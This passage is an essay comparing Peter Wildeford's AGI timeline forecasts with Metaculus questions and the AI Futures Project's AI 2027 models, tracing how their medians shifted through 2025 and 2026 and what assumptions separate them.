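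There is little public record of how Wildeford himself weighed these developments. At the end of 2025 he discussed chip controls, agents, costs and robotics on the Cognitive Revolution's *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show*. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (29 April 2026) has a chapter of about eleven minutes called "AGI policy timelines", but its published notes don't include a forecast year. His last written forecast with dates appears to be the one about automated science from 2 November 2025, three weeks before Opus 4.5 came out.

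The only later record is FutureSearch's 2026 chart, which shows his estimate moving later while METR's results led other forecasters to move theirs earlier. He may have had reasons to discount those results. The chart may also compare an early 2025 estimate with one he made that autumn, in which case the move doesn't show how he reacted to the models of 2026.

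## How his dates compare with Metaculus and AI 2027

Wildeford's August 2025 forecast, AI 2027 and the Metaculus forecast of the time are about different events, so comparing their dates directly is misleading. Wildeford's median of 2033 was almost identical to the Metaculus date and six years later than 2027, but none of AI 2027's forecasters had an overall median as early as 2027 when it came out.

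### Three different events

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when a single system would be able to:

- pass a text-based Turing test good enough for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
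- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the SAT's math section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play

The stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to catch it out
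- control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from the instructions
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad exam of academic knowledge
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Neither list mentions jobs. The strict question would stay open if an AI could do every kind of office work but couldn't build the model car, and a system that passed all four tests might still do a job badly.

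AI 2027's forecasters estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as a system that would let the company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. These tasks include carrying out experiments but not choosing which ones to run. The milestone is reached once the company has the system internally, whereas Metaculus requires a public announcement.

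The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now uses other milestones. An Automated Coder exists once a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If Wildeford uses AGI to mean AI that can do the full range of cognitive work, TED-AI is the closest match, but it may be a stricter standard because most workers aren't top experts.

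Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption would delay AI development. Metaculus users have to allow for all of these. Wildeford allowed for them in 2023 and didn't say whether he still did in 2025. So even people who agreed completely about the technology would give earlier dates under the AI Futures Project's assumptions than on Metaculus.

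### The dates at four moments

The table gives medians, with the date of each forecast in brackets where it differs from the date of the row.

| Moment | Metaculus, weakly general | Metaculus, strict | AI 2027's forecasters | Wildeford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | April 2030 (early 2025) | Superhuman coder: 2028 to 2033 | No dated median |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | June 2033 (late October) | Superhuman coder, Lifland's two models: 2029 and 2030 (May) | AGI: 2033 |
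| Turn of 2026 | April 2028 (about March) | April 2033 (February) | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | No AGI median |
| Latest | September 2027 (second half of 2026) | April 2030 (November 2026 or later) | Superhuman AI researcher: May to November 2027 (November 2026) | No dated year |

While the AI 2027 team was writing the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. For a superhuman coder, Jurkovic had a median of 2028, Lifland had 2030, and three professional forecasters at FutureSearch had 2033. A member of the team pointed out in *Comments on AI 2027* that neither Jurkovic nor the FutureSearch forecasters had written the scenario. The FutureSearch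 forecasters were, if anything, more cautious than Wildeford was that August, since they expected only a superhuman coder by the date he gave for AGI.

In early 2025, the strict question on Metaculus had a median of 4 April 2030, and half the probability fell between October 2026 and April 2038. That spring, a reviewer of AI 2027 observed that Metaculus's AGI forecast peaked around the end of 2027, although its median was 2031 by then. Metaculus users and the AI 2027 team therefore hardly disagreed about the most likely date.

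Around August 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 19 April 2027. The nearest dated figure for the strict question is from late October, when its median was June 2033 and the weakly general median had moved to October 2027. The two "AGI" medians were therefore more than five and a half years apart on the same day, nearly as large a gap as the one between Wildeford's 2033 and the year in AI 2027's title. His agreement with the strict question's median is also hard to interpret, because if his AGI doesn't need to handle a robot, he may have expected slower progress on cognitive work than Metaculus users did and still reached the same year.

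That autumn was a low point for expectations. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalled that reasoning models didn't seem to generalize as well as people had hoped, and that nearly everyone found agents too unreliable to use. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The forecasters' own medians moved less. Lifland went from 2030 to early 2032, and Kokotajlo from 2028 to late 2029, though the milestones aren't quite the same. TED-AI, an AI as good as top experts at everything, must also be able to code, so Lifland's median for it can hardly have been before 2032. He and Wildeford may have barely disagreed about when AGI would arrive at the turn of 2026.

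Longterm Wiki's copy of the strict question, saved on 26 February 2026, still had a median of April 2033. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cited a combination of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that gave 50% by 2030. That date is probably earlier because the combination mixed questions with easier and harder criteria.

### The reversal in 2026

By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had undone much of its December shift. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that METR's time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but because of new results Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that cut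 alone moves the date about six months earlier.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave medians of January 2030, November 2027 and January 2029 respectively. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so he hadn't ruled out a very long wait. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

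months to arrival = doubling time × log2((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the milestone would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. But the present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in a survey. METR's study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the date by almost two years, to around April 2030.

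Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance even in the version of their model by Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them. Their medians for a superhuman AI researcher are now between May and November 2027, whereas Kokotajlo had previously put even odds on one before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

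They got part of this result by keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. If the true speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range, AI's share of it is only about 1.2 times, and most of those runs should have been excluded. But the shift doesn't depend entirely on AI further speeding up its own development. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration also predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating what staff report about AI's effect on their work gives mid-2028.

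Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were reacting late to evidence the companies had been publishing for months.

Metaculus users have moved earlier too. One page from the second half of 2026 shows Metaculus medians of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the strict question. After the AI Futures Project's November post, the strict median was 15 April 2030, within two weeks of its early 2025 date. In between, users had moved it to a date three years later and then brought it forward again. Over roughly the same period, Wildeford's only known revision, on FutureSearch's chart, was to a later date.

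### Which assumptions separate Wildeford from AI 2027

Wildeford doesn't seem to have published an assessment of AI 2027's model. The closest he has come is his October 2025 statement that AGI wasn't coming in 2027. At the time, that statement contradicted the scenario's title more than its forecasters' medians. It now directly contradicts the group's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and he hasn't publicly indicated whether he still believes it.

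The speed-up from AI doing AI research probably matters most. Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that making researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only about 15%, because experiments have to wait for computing power. Jurkovic assumed that algorithms accounted for half of all AI progress, so the overall gain would be only 7% or 8%. A 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress would be very large by comparison. A major reason the December 2025 model gave later dates was that it assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation. That month the team also disclosed that a coding error in one of its earlier models had exaggerated these speed-ups and made its median about nine months too early.

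Wildeford has said that AI good at programming could start a feedback loop, but not how much his 2033 median accounts for this loop. Suppose the median doesn't account for it at all, and that six and a half years of progress at the normal pace remain at the end of 2026. At 1.7 times that pace, the remaining progress would take less than four years and the median would move to autumn 2030, even if his view of what AGI requires stayed the same. Someone who distrusts METR's estimate, or who thinks faster coding doesn't help with the parts of AGI that are still missing, has no reason to make this adjustment.

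The shape of the curve could also explain several years of the difference. AI 2027's forecasters give a 40–45% probability to the superexponential curve, which reaches an infinite horizon in June 2031 if the first doubling after GPT-5 takes seven months. A forecaster using that curve would need to add about two years for something else, such as messy work, to get to 2033. Wildeford hasn't said how much weight he gives the superexponential curve.

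They also seem to disagree about how much a long coding horizon proves. Wildeford thinks coding skill runs ahead of other skills because it is easier to train. In July 2026, Wiblin made the related argument that as AI takes over coding, coding becomes a smaller part of AI researchers' work, and AI's progress on the long, messy tasks that remain could lag by many years. He also cited METR's rule of thumb that a model always succeeds at about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. More attempts help only with the middle group, so a company still needs people for the tasks the model never completes.

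The AI Futures Project essentially replies that AI doesn't have to be good at everything at first, because once it can do research, it can build a successor that handles the remaining work. The Project's newer milestone at least includes choosing experiments, which the superhuman coder milestone did not.

### Who has been nearer so far

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) is the best attempt to score recent forecasts. It compares 18 months of predictions with what happened on math and coding benchmarks, METR's time horizon, AI use at work and company revenue. Superforecasters (the people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

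Some forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one.

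Todd counted AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's own grading. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the pace at about 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and they raised it to about 75% in July as more data came in. The scenario was too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

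Wildeford wasn't one of the forecasters whose results Todd reported. His short-term forecasts in 2025 did well on revenue and were a little too high on time horizons, so they don't show the tendency to underestimate that Todd found in superforecasters. But their target dates all fell before the acceleration that surprised so many people.

These scores are a poor basis for an AGI date. The measures overlap heavily, so one unexpected improvement in reasoning models could make a dozen forecasts wrong at once, and a forecaster who anticipated it should get credit for only one correct prediction. Most of the measures also track skills that are easy to check, where Wildeford already expected AI to do best. Todd and most others correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

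Two people could also agree about every benchmark in 2026 and still disagree by a decade about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks more training will produce research judgment and the other thinks it needs a new idea. The outcome of the AI Futures Project's November forecast will test that disagreement fairly soon, but the result may be unclear because a superhuman AI researcher is defined by what a company would rather do with its staff, which outsiders can't observe.
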